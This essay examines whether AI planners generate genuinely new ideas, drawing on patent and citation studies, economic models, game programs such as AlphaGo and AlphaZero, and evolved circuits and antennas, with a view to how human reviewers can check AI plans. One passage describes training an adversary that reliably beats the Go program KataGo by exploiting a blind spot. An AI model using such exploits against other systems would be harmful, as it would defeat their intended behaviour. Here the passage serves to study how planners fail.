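People already have more untried combinations than they can use, so a planner gains little by proposing more. Its advantage has to come from testing combinations with fewer resources or predicting which ones are worth testing.

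Inventors already predict, to some extent, which combinations will be useful. If they drew combinations at random, they would almost never repeat one, yet 40% of patents reuse an earlier combination. Some untried combinations are plainly useless, such as the espresso-making toothbrush that Youn and colleagues give as an example. Youn and colleagues also note that professions, markets and earlier choices keep technology on certain paths. To the extent that habit explains why combinations go untried, useful ones remain for a planner that doesn't share those habits, but nobody knows how much habit explains.

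The way people organise research affects how many of the possible combinations they reach. *Inventing modern invention* (2024) argues that American invention changed when industrial research laboratories replaced family collaborations with professional teams, and links the change to "an explosion of novelty". In the figures from Youn and colleagues, the share of combinations drawn from a single technology class fell from about half before 1930 to about 30% in the decades after the Second World War, and has since returned to about half. If putting specialists in one building widened the search, a system that has read the literature in all their fields might widen it again. But those laboratories also had workshops and budgets for testing, which reading alone doesn't provide.

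### How unfamiliar combinations turn out

A planner that tries unfamiliar approaches is likely to fail more often. In *Recombinant Uncertainty in Technological Search*, Fleming (2001) finds that experiments with new components and new combinations lead to inventions that are less useful on average. The usefulness of these inventions also varies more, which produces both more failures and more breakthroughs.

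Whether this favours unfamiliar ideas depends on how many attempts the inventor can make. In a hypothetical example, the values of both kinds of idea follow bell curves. Familiar ideas have an average value of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, while unfamiliar ideas have an average of −0.5 and a standard deviation of 1.5. About 37% of the unfamiliar ideas are then worth less than −1, against 16% of the familiar ones, but roughly one unfamiliar idea in 100 is worth more than 3, against one familiar idea in 740. An inventor with a single attempt does better, on average, with a familiar idea, but one who can make four or more attempts and keep only the best does better with unfamiliar ones.

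This is another reason for a planner to depart from precedent first in fields where ideas are easy to test. It could reasonably try unprecedented chip designs, which it can test in a simulator, while staying closer to precedent in foreign policy.

The papers that scientists cite together show a related pattern. In *Atypical Combinations and Scientific Impact*, Uzzi and colleagues (2013) examined 17.9 million research papers and recorded the journals of every pair of works in each paper's reference list. To estimate how often each pair of journals would appear by chance, they shuffled the citations at random while keeping the number to and from each paper the same. A pair's score is positive if it appears more often than expected by chance and negative if it appears less often, which makes it atypical. In 1980, the chemistry journal Tetrahedron scored 21.55 when paired with Experientia and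 −17.67 when paired with Life Sciences.

Most papers were very conventional. Fewer than 4% had a median score below zero. About 41% showed "tail novelty", meaning that the least typical tenth of their pairs scored below zero. The comparison most relevant to precedent groups papers by both measures and counts the "hits", which are papers in the top 5% by citations after eight years.

| Typical pairings in the paper | Hits per 100 papers, without tail novelty | Hits per 100 papers, with tail novelty |
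|---|---|---|
| Less conventional than the median paper | 2.05 | 5.33 |
| More conventional than the median paper | 5.82 | 9.11 |

Papers that are largely familiar but contain a few unusual pairings are the most successful, and only 6.7% of papers fit this description. Unusual pairings (tail novelty) appeared in 49.7% of papers with three or more authors, against 36.1% of single-author papers, and the multi-author papers were otherwise no less conventional. *International Research Collaboration* (2018) summarises a separate analysis of 9.2 million interdisciplinary papers, which also found that papers with statistically rare journal pairs had the highest relative citation counts.

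If successful AI plans follow the human pattern, a reviewer should expect to recognise most of a plan and find only a few connections between fields unfamiliar. The data don't show that the familiar part made those papers succeed, though. Conventional papers also have a larger audience ready to cite them, and Uzzi and colleagues acknowledge that the advantage may come partly from working on topics other scientists already follow. If reviewers of scientific proposals are also biased against novelty, some of the strangest good ideas are missing from the data.

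Reference lists are also an imperfect guide to what a scientist did. Newton worked out much of his physics with the calculus, which he had invented, but presented the results in the *Principia* through accepted geometry. A citation count based on the book would have missed the calculus, which was the new component. A count can also suggest a combination that was never made, as when an author cites a distant journal in passing and uses nothing from it.

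Feng Shi and James Evans asked where the surprising combinations come from. Their preprint, *Science and Technology Advance through Surprise* (2019; final version 2023), scores a combination as more surprising the less probable it was, given earlier research. They compare three possible sources of surprise: scientists with unusual careers, teams that bring together unusual backgrounds, and "expeditions", in which researchers publish for an audience far from their own field. Most of the unpredictable successes came from expeditions, with scientists from one field solving a problem in a distant one.

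This suggests that much of the value comes from applying a method to a problem whose usual experts don't know the method. A language model's training data covers both the method and the problem, so the model starts with an advantage few human outsiders have.

Shi and Evans also found that they could predict combinations much better by treating each one as a whole than as a set of pairs. Two groups of three ideas can contain equally common pairs while one group is far more surprising than the other. A reviewer who checks a plan two components at a time would presumably miss this difference.

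The distance between the fields an idea combines is a poor guide to whether it is fundamentally new. Kaplan and Vakili measured novelty from the text of patents instead of their classification codes in *The double-edged sword of recombination*. The patents that started new topics tended to come from narrow search within one area, while broader recombination was associated with economic value. One possible explanation is that people who work on a subject for a long time are more likely to notice that its accepted ideas don't work. If the same is true of machines, a planner's wide reading would mainly help it find valuable combinations, and fundamentally new ideas would be more likely to come from long, concentrated work on one problem.

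### Discoveries made more than once

When two people independently reach the same result, it was probably within reach of what both already knew. Newton and Leibniz each developed calculus, and Darwin and Wallace each arrived at natural selection. Darwin and Wallace had both travelled widely as naturalists and read Malthus on population, so they started from many of the same components.

In 1922 William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of well over a hundred discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently, and asked whether inventions are inevitable. *The structure of invention* (2007), by the economist Brian Arthur, describes Ogburn as one of several American writers who reacted against the belief that radical novelty was the work of great men of genius. In 1961 the sociologist Robert Merton went further and argued that multiple discovery is the normal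 pattern in science. He suggested that many discoveries look unique only because the other people working on them stopped when they learned that somebody had already published.

People can duplicate each other's discoveries often and still leave many others within reach unfound. Suppose a field has 1,000 discoveries within reach, and 1,000 scientists each make one of them, chosen at random and without knowing what the others are doing. On average, 368 discoveries have no finder, 368 have one, and 264 have two or more, so more than 40% of the discoveries made are duplicated.

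A planner that searched the field again could find those 368 discoveries. They would be new to everyone but no further from existing knowledge than the ones people found, and a reviewer would usually see how they followed from it. Real scientists crowd into popular problems instead of choosing at random, which leaves more discoveries unfound for the same number of attempts.

The lists include only ideas that someone found, so they cannot show how many discoveries are beyond what people could reach from what they knew. The count also depends on how broadly a historian describes each discovery. Leibniz's calculus and Newton's were the same invention in outline but had different notation and foundations. Two plans that share a one-line description may likewise differ in the details that determine whether they are safe.

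### What economists expect AI to change

Since testing is the bottleneck, some economists model AI as a way to choose what to test. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) describes three such papers by Ajay Agrawal, John McHale and Alexander Oettl. The first, from 2018, shows how better algorithms may guide scientists to the combinations most likely to yield valuable discoveries. The later two treat innovation as a search in several stages, in which a model ranks candidate molecules, materials or designs before anyone tests them. Better predictions make the search shorter and less expensive.

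A model could greatly reduce the number of trials needed. If 1% of the 499,500 pairs worked, testing at random would take about 100 trials for each success. If a model flagged 90% of the working pairs and wrongly flagged 5% of the others, researchers who tested only the flagged pairs would need about 6.5 trials for each success.

But a model that learned from past results will probably be less accurate about combinations unlike any in the record. If it flags only half the good pairs and wrongly flags 20% of the bad ones, researchers need about 41 trials. They would do better to follow its advice on familiar combinations, so using AI would draw research towards precedent even though the model can suggest any combination. Bazzichi and colleagues cite a similar worry, the "streetlight effect", in which AI directs effort to subjects that already have plenty of data.

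Their own model grants that AI is especially good at helping with distant combinations and asks whether firms would then choose them. The argument runs as follows:

- Each firm chooses how distant the ideas it combines will be. Distant combinations succeed less often but add more to knowledge and earn more.
- AI does a fixed share of research tasks. Raising that share speeds up discovery at every distance, and proportionally more at long distances.
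- A successful firm has a monopoly until the next innovation displaces it.
- A distant success opens more opportunities for later research, so rivals can displace its inventor sooner.
- New firms enter research as long as they can expect a profit.

The version of the model that the paper simulates assumes that, with the baseline settings, raising AI's share of tasks from zero to 80% multiplies the base rate of discovery by about 1.9 at a distance of one unit and by about 6.3 at three units. If firms cared only about what they could discover, they would reach further and further.

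Competition can reverse this. As AI takes on more tasks, rivals also become faster, so a firm has less time to earn back the cost of an ambitious project. In the baseline simulation, the distance that firms choose rises until AI does about 80% of research tasks, and then falls. In a simulation where distant discoveries open up more opportunities for rivals, the peak comes at about 25%. If distant discoveries open no more opportunities than nearby ones, more automation never shortens the distance.

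Bazzichi and colleagues chose the settings instead of estimating them from data, and the peak can move from 80% to 25%, so these percentages should not be read as forecasts. The model is more useful for showing that novelty depends on what a planner's owner gets paid for, as well as on what the planner can do. A highly capable system might produce conventional plans because its owner needs quick returns. In the model, firms may also choose shorter distances than would be best for society, because they ignore the benefits that later inventors draw from their work.

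The model treats every innovation as a combination of existing ideas, so it cannot represent a new component. It can be used to predict how widely firms will draw on known fields, but not whether AI would add something from outside them.

In two 2025 papers that Bazzichi and colleagues summarise, Joshua Gans models AI as a tool for filling gaps between known points. Limited or moderate AI makes it easier to work in well-understood areas, so scientists do more incremental research, and they pursue more novel research only once AI is capable enough. In the *Bridging Distant Ideas* model, by contrast, heavier use of AI can make research more conventional. Gans's model implies that conventional results from today's tools are poor evidence of what later tools will produce.

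Early data suggest that AI's overall effect is to concentrate research on fewer topics. According to the same summary, Hao and colleagues (2026) found that, in scientific papers from 1980 to 2025, researchers who adopted AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't, while the range of topics shrank by 4.63%. AI may not have caused the whole difference in output, because adopters may differ from other scientists in many ways. The summary also reports that Hill and Stein (2026) found a shift towards less-studied topics after the release of AlphaFold2, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins. Basic research grew on proteins whose structures had been unknown, relative to those with structures already on record. Researchers had stayed away from the first group because they lacked structural data, which AlphaFold2 supplied.

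## What superhuman game players did that people had not done

Games allow the most direct comparison between human and superhuman planning because players have recorded so many of them, in some cases over centuries. Anyone can search those records to see whether a person played a program's move first. The answer depends on how finely the searcher divides the plan, as it did with the twist lock. Almost every complete game of Go is new, but people have already placed a stone on every point of the board. The most informative unit is between these two in size. It is a technique that players name and teach, such as the fork in chess, in which one piece attacks two others at once.

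### Known moves that people had misjudged

In the early 1990s Gerald Tesauro of IBM built TD-Gammon, a program that learned backgammon by playing against itself. Its neural network, a program whose numbers change during training, estimated who would win from any position. After each move TD-Gammon adjusted those numbers to bring its previous estimate closer to its new one. After about 1.5 million games it played nearly as well as the best people, and some of its opening choices were better than theirs.

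The best-known example concerns the opening rolls 2-1, 4-1 and 5-1. Experts of the 1970s and 1980s usually used the 1 to "slot", leaving a single piece on a valuable point near home and hoping to secure the point next turn. The opponent can hit that piece with 15 of the 36 possible rolls and send it back to the start. TD-Gammon gave a higher rating to separating the two pieces furthest from home, a quieter move that players had long known. Experts checked this rating with rollouts, in which a computer plays out a position thousands of times with random dice and averages the results. Most tournament players then gave up slotting with a 4-1 or 5-1, though later programs rate the two moves as nearly equal after a 2-1. TD-Gammon had changed the ranking of two old moves, and players could explain the change, because a piece that is hit loses 20 steps and this loss outweighs the value of the point.

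Pluribus, a poker program that Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm built in 2019, learned six-player no-limit Texas hold'em by self-play and beat professionals over 10,000 hands. Players had long advised against "limping", which means entering a hand by matching the minimum bet instead of raising. Pluribus independently arrived at much the same strategy. It limped early in its training and gradually stopped, except in the small blind, the seat that has already paid half the minimum bet.

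Contrary to the usual advice, Pluribus often made the "donk bet", in which a player who merely called in one round of betting opens the next. The move was familiar, but Pluribus used it far more often than professionals do and chose different cards to use it with. A reviewer who judged its decisions one at a time would have found a precedent for every bet and missed this difference in strategy. Professionals can explain that they mix their bets to avoid revealing their cards, but they cannot work out the right frequencies in their heads.

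### Move 37 and the corner sequences

Go players take turns placing stones on a grid, and each tries to surround more of the board than the other. In March 2016, AlphaGo, a program from the AI company DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, four games to one. AlphaGo had learned first from human games and then from playing against itself.

AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game was a shoulder hit, in which a player puts a stone diagonally above an opponent's stone to press it down towards the edge of the board. Every serious player knows the technique. Professionals usually played it on the fourth line from the edge, against a stone on the third. AlphaGo played it on the fifth line, which lets the opponent take territory along the fourth, and most teachers thought that too generous. Fifth-line shoulder hits appear in older professional games, but rarely. Judged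 by named techniques, move 37 was therefore a known technique played in a setting where people had learned not to use it.

*Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* reports that AlphaGo put the chance of a human playing the move at 1 in 10,000. Moves that unlikely can still occur in a large record of human play, so the figure does not prove that the move was beyond human reach, although people often quote it as proof. AlphaGo had learned to predict human play from about 30 million positions. If each position offered just one move that unlikely, people would have played about 3,000 such moves. Commentators who first suspected a mistake could also explain later that the move limited Lee's prospects on the right side while helping AlphaGo build a position in the centre.

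AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind presented in 2017, is a better test because it started with only the rules. *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity* reports that it won 89–11 against AlphaGo Master, the version that had beaten Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player. If the way people play Go were largely an accident of history, a system that started with only the rules should have played very differently.

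AlphaGo Zero's play had a great deal in common with human play. Over centuries, professionals have worked out joseki, standard sequences of moves in a corner that give both players a fair result. AlphaGo Zero found several of the common joseki during its training and used them for a time, but later played other variations more often, some of which people had never recorded. It also learned about ladders, zigzag chases that can run across the whole board, only late in its training, whereas human beginners learn about them early.

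Among other changes, human Go players adopted the programs' early invasion of a corner at the 3-3 point, three lines from each edge. The invasion was ancient, but players had used it later in the game because an early invader wins a small corner while giving the opponent a strong wall facing the centre. The programs invaded within the first few moves and left out some exchanges that had made the wall stronger. After much study, professionals concluded that they had overvalued the wall.

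After his defeat, Ke Jie said that computers had shown humans to be "completely wrong" about Go. That is hard to reconcile with AlphaGo Zero's rediscovery of joseki from scratch, though he said it before DeepMind published the program's training history. A beaten champion can also be surprised by play that has precedent. In 1997, Garry Kasparov and other grandmasters were astonished when Deep Blue built up a positional advantage and then denied him any counterplay. Kasparov was surprised because a computer had played like a strong human, and he accused IBM of cheating.

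### What AlphaZero had in common with human players

DeepMind next applied AlphaGo Zero's method to chess, in a program called AlphaZero. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) searched its neural network for human chess concepts. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world chess champion, was a co-author.

A chess concept here means a rule that assigns a number to each position. Some rules are simple, such as whether a player still has both bishops, while others score the safety of the king or the mobility of the pieces. McGrath and colleagues wrote 116 such rules and took others from Stockfish 8, an engine that evaluates positions with rules designed by human programmers. They fed up to 100,000 positions from human games into AlphaZero. For each concept and each layer of the network, they fitted a weighted sum of the layer's internal numbers to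 the concept's value and checked the fit on other positions. They repeated this for networks saved at different stages of training.

Before training, the weighted sums mostly predicted the concepts poorly, and for many concepts they did not improve much until about 32,000 of the million training steps, when they improved quickly. McGrath and colleagues also measured how much each type of piece contributed to AlphaZero's estimate of who would win. After 128,000 steps, the results were close to the values that beginners learn, in which a queen is worth nine pawns and a rook five. Nobody had rewarded AlphaZero for resembling human players, so this is strong evidence for the prediction that systems learning from scratch rediscover what people know.

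The evidence covers only part of the network. For most concepts the fit stopped improving by about the tenth of 20 layers, so the later layers were doing something that the list of human concepts did not describe. An automatic method for splitting the network's activity into recurring patterns found many in the later layers that nobody could explain. As AlphaZero grew stronger, its agreement with Stockfish about threats first rose and then fell. A good fit shows that the information is present, but not that the program uses it to choose moves. *How AlphaZero Learns Chess* quotes Kramnik telling the chess journalist Peter Doggers that some patterns AlphaZero finds meaningful "make little sense for humans". He suspected that people were missing something important.

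AlphaZero narrowed its range of first moves in chess as it trained, while human players widened theirs over centuries. Before training, AlphaZero treated all 20 legal first moves as equally good, which corresponds to 4.32 bits of uncertainty. After a million training steps, the uncertainty was 2.86 bits, equivalent to choosing among about seven equally likely moves. Between 1400 and 1800, nearly all human players began by advancing the king's pawn two squares, and the uncertainty was 0.33 bits, or about 1.3 equally likely moves. By the end of the twentieth century, it had risen to 1.87 bits among top players, or about 3.7 moves. The comparison is rough because the human records come mostly from experts, while AlphaZero's include its games as a beginner.

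Training the same system again did not always produce the same player. In the Ruy Lopez, a famous chess opening, Black has two main replies that experts now consider equally good. Two training runs gave one reply a probability of about 90%, and two others gave the second reply more than 85%. Chance determined which reply became dominant in each run, but people had long played both.

### Concepts that human games lack

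Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, went looking for the knowledge that AlphaZero had and people did not. They represented a concept as a direction in the network's internal numbers, so that any position scores higher or lower along it. Their search had four steps:

1. They took two versions of AlphaZero, one slightly stronger than the other, and kept the positions in which the two preferred different moves. Concepts found there should be ones that AlphaZero learned late.
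2. For each position they compared the line of play that AlphaZero chose with worse lines that it had considered. They looked for a direction that scored the chosen line higher at every step, and preferred directions that used few of the network's numbers.
3. They tested whether another player could learn the concept. The pupil was an earlier AlphaZero network that chose the right move in fewer than 20% of the concept's positions. It trained on some of these positions and then faced others. The search for a suitable pupil eliminated 97.6% of the concepts.
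4. They tried to rebuild each concept from patterns in AlphaZero's games and from an equal number of patterns in grandmaster games. They kept it only if AlphaZero's patterns always worked better, which removed another 27.1%.

About 17 of every 1,000 candidates survived. The last step is a limited test of novelty. It shows that AlphaZero's games express a concept better than human games do, so a surviving concept could still appear in some human games. It also measures both sets of games through AlphaZero's own network.

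Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to learn the surviving concepts. Each tried a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions to them, and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before study | Correct after study |
|---|---|---|
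| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

Performance improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12, which looks too small. Scores change by whole puzzles, so if each concept counts as one observation, this pattern of gains and losses implies a standard error of at least 0.3. The gain would still be unlikely to be pure chance, but it would be much less certain.

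A larger problem is that no grandmaster studied unrelated AlphaZero positions for comparison. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that AlphaZero's solutions may simply have encouraged the players to look for stranger moves, and they describe the human experiment as a proof of concept. They did make this comparison with the neural network pupils, which learned much less from random AlphaZero positions than from positions that shared a concept.

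In one of the puzzles, the natural move for White is to bring a bishop to a good square in the centre. AlphaZero instead sends it two squares further, where a black pawn can chase it back to that central square. The pawn's advance weakens the defence around Black's king, so several moves later White can give up the queen for a bishop and a knight and still have the better position. Without the pawn's advance, the same sacrifice would lose.

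Provoking a weakness and sacrificing a queen are both old ideas. Schut and colleagues say the individual strategies were known but their combined use in these positions was new, so the concept belongs at the level of new combinations. The grandmaster called a related move useful but "not natural".

*Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, a post on the chess site Lichess, doubts that the grandmasters lacked a concept. It argues that people often notice an idea but reject it because they miss one critical move further on, and that evaluating ideas is often harder than finding them. The puzzle fits this explanation well, since its result depends on whether one pawn has moved one square. If the post is right, AlphaZero's advantage in such positions is mostly in calculation, and an expert who sees the full line can check it. The teaching experiment cannot settle this, because practice could improve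 either a player's concepts or their willingness to calculate unusual moves.

### A win that an expert could not learn

The best example of play that experts could not explain came from an endgame database rather than a learning system, long before AlphaZero. For more than a century, chess books taught that a king and knight could usually hold out against a king and two bishops. The defence relied on a position that Josef Kling and Bernhard Horwitz published in 1851. In 1983 Ken Thompson of Bell Labs built a database of this five-piece endgame. It showed that the bishops almost always win, though it can take 66 moves.

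John Roycroft, a British endgame expert, tried to master the win using Thompson's database. He understood some stages, but even after long study he could not win reliably against the database's best defence. The moves that drive the defender out of the Kling and Horwitz position seemed to follow no plan that he could put into words. A computer could easily verify each move, but the sequence did not break down into techniques that players already had. If named techniques are counted as the components of a plan, this sequence is the strongest candidate for a new component in any game.

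Donald Michie, a British pioneer of AI who worked with Roycroft on the problem, had a general explanation. A program can play an endgame perfectly by looking up each position in an enormous table, which takes a great deal of memory and almost no calculation. It can also work out each move from the rules, which takes little memory but an enormous amount of calculation. People can do neither, so they remember a moderate number of patterns and calculate a few steps from them. Michie called the methods that suit these limits the "human window", and argued that programs in settings such as nuclear power stations and air traffic control should use only such methods, even if this made them less efficient.

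Whether a plan falls inside the window depends partly on how much work people have done on it. John Nunn, a grandmaster and mathematician, later spent years studying endgame databases, found patterns small enough to remember, and wrote books that turned many of the databases' results into advice for players.

Researchers now hope that language models can do some of this work. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), a collection of anecdotes about surprising AI behaviour, says that models can now explain their moves in English. However, *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (2026) found that such explanations often relied on surface features. It asked eight language models to explain why a chess engine prefers one move to another, then tested whether the idea in each explanation could also distinguish good positions from bad ones elsewhere. Often it could not. The paper offers a method for finding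 reusable ideas that also works for Go, draughts and shogi. A good score on its test shows only that an idea is useful to players, and the engine may have chosen the move for some other reason.

### How Go players used what the programs found

If superhuman Go had been beyond human understanding, professionals could have copied its moves but would have gained little once an opponent left the memorised line. In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) examined more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. They used a superhuman program to compare the chance of winning after each human move with the chance after the program's own choice, which required 58 billion simulated game patterns. They also recorded which moves were novel, meaning nobody had made them before at that point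 in a game.

Human decisions improved after superhuman programs appeared. Novel moves also became more common, and they became associated with better decisions. *Computers and chess masters* summarises two related studies. In one, move quality was fairly stable until a free program became available in 2017, then rose by about two percentage points within two years, with younger players gaining most. In the other, Korean professionals who had no access to the programs during their military service did not improve significantly, while their peers did. This difference makes it much more likely that the programs caused the improvement.

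The rise in novelty is harder to interpret, because some of the moves that no person had played before were copied from programs. The association between novelty and quality cannot show how many of the new moves the players thought of themselves.

The new moves also changed Go less than their reputation suggests. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* (Beheim, 2025) analysed 118,348 games between people from 1600 to 2024. The distribution of opening moves changed sharply in 2018, but the rate of change returned to its earlier level within a few years. Beheim also mapped games by the similarity of their first 50 moves. After AlphaGo, professionals' games spread out a little within the known groups of openings but formed no new groups. People had made a larger change without AI in the early 1930s, when young professionals such as Kitani Minoru and Go Seigen abandoned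 openings that had dominated for generations. Most of their experiments had disappeared by the 1990s.

Beheim's results are compatible with those of Shin and colleagues, because a game can follow a familiar opening and still contain a new move at the twentieth turn. Together, the results suggest that the programs mostly introduced new variations within strategies that people already had. People may also have been moving towards the programs' choices before the programs existed. *Hybrid social learning* cites a replay of 300 years of human games in which the choices of a program similar to AlphaGo Zero matched the players' moves increasingly often over time. The match rate rose steeply from 2017, when such a program became public.

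Statistics about playing style have so far been poor at identifying unprecedented moves. *AI sustains higher strategic tension than humans in chess* (2025) measured how much the pieces on the board threaten and protect one another, and found that engines keep this tension high for longer than people do. It notes that the measure cannot clearly distinguish fundamentally artificial play from play that is simply stronger. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (2026) found that high tension is even more ambiguous in Go, where random play, beginners' skirmishes and the coordinated play of top professionals and programs can all produce it.

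### Weaker players with new ideas

Lee Sedol won the fourth game of his match against AlphaGo with an unexpected move, move 78, which wedged a stone between two of AlphaGo's. AlphaGo had estimated a 1-in-10,000 chance of that move being played, the same as for move 37. It replied badly and soon lost. Later analysis suggests that the move should have failed against the best defence. It worked because AlphaGo misjudged the resulting position.

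In 2022, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues looked for such weaknesses systematically by training a program to beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs, rather than to play Go well. Their attacker won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman strength, although ordinary amateurs could beat the attacker. It led KataGo to form a ring of stones around a small group, then surrounded the ring. KataGo did not defend the ring until it was too late to save it, and the loss of so many stones decided the game.

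Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, studied the attack and used it to win 14 of 15 games against a program based on KataGo, without a computer's help during play. The method used only basic Go tactics, surrounding a large group and distracting the opponent elsewhere. A competent human opponent would have noticed the threat in time, which may be why people had never developed the method into a strategy. KataGo's developers added examples of such positions to its training, but researchers could still train new attackers that beat it.

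Self-play had not prepared KataGo for this because its usual opponent, a copy of itself, had the same blind spot. A planner can therefore be superhuman in the situations it trained on and still miss a danger that an amateur would see. In such cases a reviewer who is weaker overall may still help, particularly one who has studied how the planner fails.

### Rules, scores and free trials

The rules of a game define every action a player can take. A Go program cannot add a new kind of stone the way Keith Tantlinger added a twist lock to the shipping container, so most of what it discovers has to be a new use or arrangement of old techniques. Games are therefore a poor place to look for new components, and the large amount of recombination in them is weaker evidence about planners that can design equipment, write software or negotiate with people.

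Exact scoring also gives a game a single goal that everyone knows. AlphaGo maximised its chance of winning rather than its margin, so it sometimes gave up points to make a lead safer. Commentators first took some of these moves for errors, but they knew the goal and could work out the reason. People affected by a plan for a port may disagree about what the plan should achieve, so an odd sacrifice in it may benefit some of them at the expense of others.

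Trials in a game are quick, cheap and harmless, so a program can run millions of them, whereas nobody can reorganise a port thousands of times. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in its first three days of training, which would take a person about 560 years at one game an hour, nonstop. Most of its early ideas were terrible, but it could try them without doing any harm. It could also drop a joseki (a standard corner sequence) that people had trusted for centuries after testing the alternatives in thousands of games.

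## Hardware and algorithms designed by automated search

The designer of a circuit or an antenna may use anything that physics allows, whereas a Go player may only make the moves in the rules. A program that designs hardware could therefore find new components as well as new arrangements of old ones. Engineers can then build the result and test whether it works.

Evolutionary search, one of the oldest methods of this kind, produces new candidates by making small random changes to the best designs so far or by joining parts of two of them. Learned inverse design speeds up the scoring of candidates. Researchers train a neural network on many simulated structures until it can predict a new structure's behaviour much faster than the simulator can. They then search for a structure whose predicted behaviour matches what they want.

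In this section, "component" means a device or sub-circuit that engineers name and teach, such as a filter or a helical antenna. Single transistors, mirrors and lengths of wire are too small to be useful units, because almost every design is made of them.

### A circuit that used more than its wiring

Thompson (1996), in *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, used evolutionary search to configure a real chip. He used 100 cells from the chip's array, each of which could perform a simple logical operation and connect to its four neighbours. The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kilohertz tone from a 10 kilohertz tone by giving a steady high voltage for one and a steady low voltage for the other.

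An engineer would normally time the incoming signal with a clock or with a resistor and capacitor. Thompson's circuit had neither. Each cell reacted in a few nanoseconds, roughly 100,000 times faster than the signals it had to tell apart, and many people thought the task was impossible.

A string of 1,800 bits described each circuit. The program started with 50 random strings, loaded each one onto the chip and tested it for five seconds. It copied the best string unchanged into the next generation and produced the other 49 by combining and mutating good ones. After about 4,100 generations the circuit worked perfectly. The run of 5,000 generations took two to three weeks and tested at most 250,000 of the 2¹⁸⁰⁰ possible circuits.

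The search succeeded only because the score rewarded small improvements. In earlier experiments Thompson had checked only whether the output was above or below a threshold, and those runs failed.

To find out how the circuit worked, Thompson held cells at constant values and found that only 32 affected its performance. Some of these had no wired path to the output, yet the circuit got worse when he held them constant, and holding one of them constant nearly stopped it from working. He suggested that they affected neighbouring cells through the power supply or electromagnetic coupling, but did not establish which.

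Human engineers divide a system into parts they can understand separately, and restrict how the parts affect one another. Thompson points out that evolutionary search needs no such restrictions. A reviewer who knew what every cell was supposed to do would therefore have learned very little about this circuit. It contained no sub-circuit that an engineer would have recognised, so it belongs at the level of new components. The general idea had precedents, since some analogue chip designers already used the natural behaviour of silicon.

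The circuit worked well on tones that had not been used in the search. Its output was steadily high for every tone above 4.5 kilohertz and steadily low for every tone below 1.6 kilohertz. It was less robust to other changes. The chip's temperature had varied over a range of about 10°C during the search, and outside that range the output began to flicker. When Thompson moved the best circuit to another corner of the same chip, its score fell by about 7%. Another circuit from the final population was almost perfect in the new corner, and 100 more generations restored perfect performance.

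### Antennas and chip layouts

In March 2006 NASA launched three small satellites for its Space Technology 5 mission, with antennas designed by evolutionary search. The designers used two programs, one that built an antenna from a branching set of instructions and one that adjusted a list of numbers. Hornby, Lohn and Linden report that the best antenna from each program outperformed the mission contractor's hand-designed antenna. Lohn, Hornby and colleagues describe the contractor's antenna as a quadrifilar helix, a standard type with four wires wound around a common axis.

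The evolved antennas were oddly bent wires. Wire antennas were already familiar and only the shape was new, so these count as modified components. Standard theory predicts how any bent wire will radiate, but it doesn't assign a separate purpose to each bend. An engineer can approve such an antenna after measuring its signal in every direction, without further explanation.

A change of launch vehicle then put the satellites into a much lower orbit, which changed the antenna's requirements. Lohn, Linden and colleagues (2005) report in *Evolutionary design of a single-wire circularly-polarized X-band antenna* that the team responded within a month. *Computer-Automated Evolution of Spacecraft X-Band Antennas* adds that the programs needed only minimal changes. The first design did not suit the new orbit, but a hand-made antenna might have needed replacing too, and the search was quick to repeat.

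A Princeton group applied inverse design to the metal structures that guide, split and filter high-frequency signals in wireless chips. Karahan, Liu and colleagues write in *Deep-learning enabled generalized inverse design of multi-port radio-frequency and sub-terahertz passives* that engineers usually choose a template and adjust its dimensions, which can take years of experience to do well. The group's method uses no template and can produce irregular patterns that no engineer would draw. The structures still do familiar jobs inside devices such as amplifiers, so they too are modified components.

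Kaushik Sengupta, who leads the group, told Electronics For You that people are still needed because the AI produces flawed layouts as well as efficient ones. One likely reason for the flaws is the optimiser's curse, since the neural network's predictions contain errors. Designers can catch these errors by running a full simulation before they make the chip.

A device with an unfamiliar shape can still be robust. FAMU-FSU College of Engineering's *Engineering Researchers Use AI and 3D Printing to Reinvent Microwave Circuit Design* describes microwave devices from another group that kept working well despite small manufacturing variations. This is the college's own announcement, so it deserves some caution.

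### Gravitational-wave detectors

LIGO, the American observatory that first detected gravitational waves, sends laser light along two four-kilometre arms and measures tiny changes in their lengths. *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors* (Krenn, Drori and Adhikari, 2023; published in *Physical Review X* in April 2025) describes a computer search for better detectors.

The main difficulty was the number of possible layouts. Ten mirrors and beam splitters already allow more than 100 million. Krenn and colleagues therefore started from one large grid of optical parts with up to 463 adjustable numbers. Making a mirror perfectly transparent removes it from the layout, so a program could change the arrangement by adjusting these numbers smoothly. Their program, Urania, improved about a thousand designs in parallel, scored them with a simulator that gravitational-wave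 physicists already used, and deleted parts that had no effect. The work took about 1.5 million processor-hours, or 170 years on a single processor.

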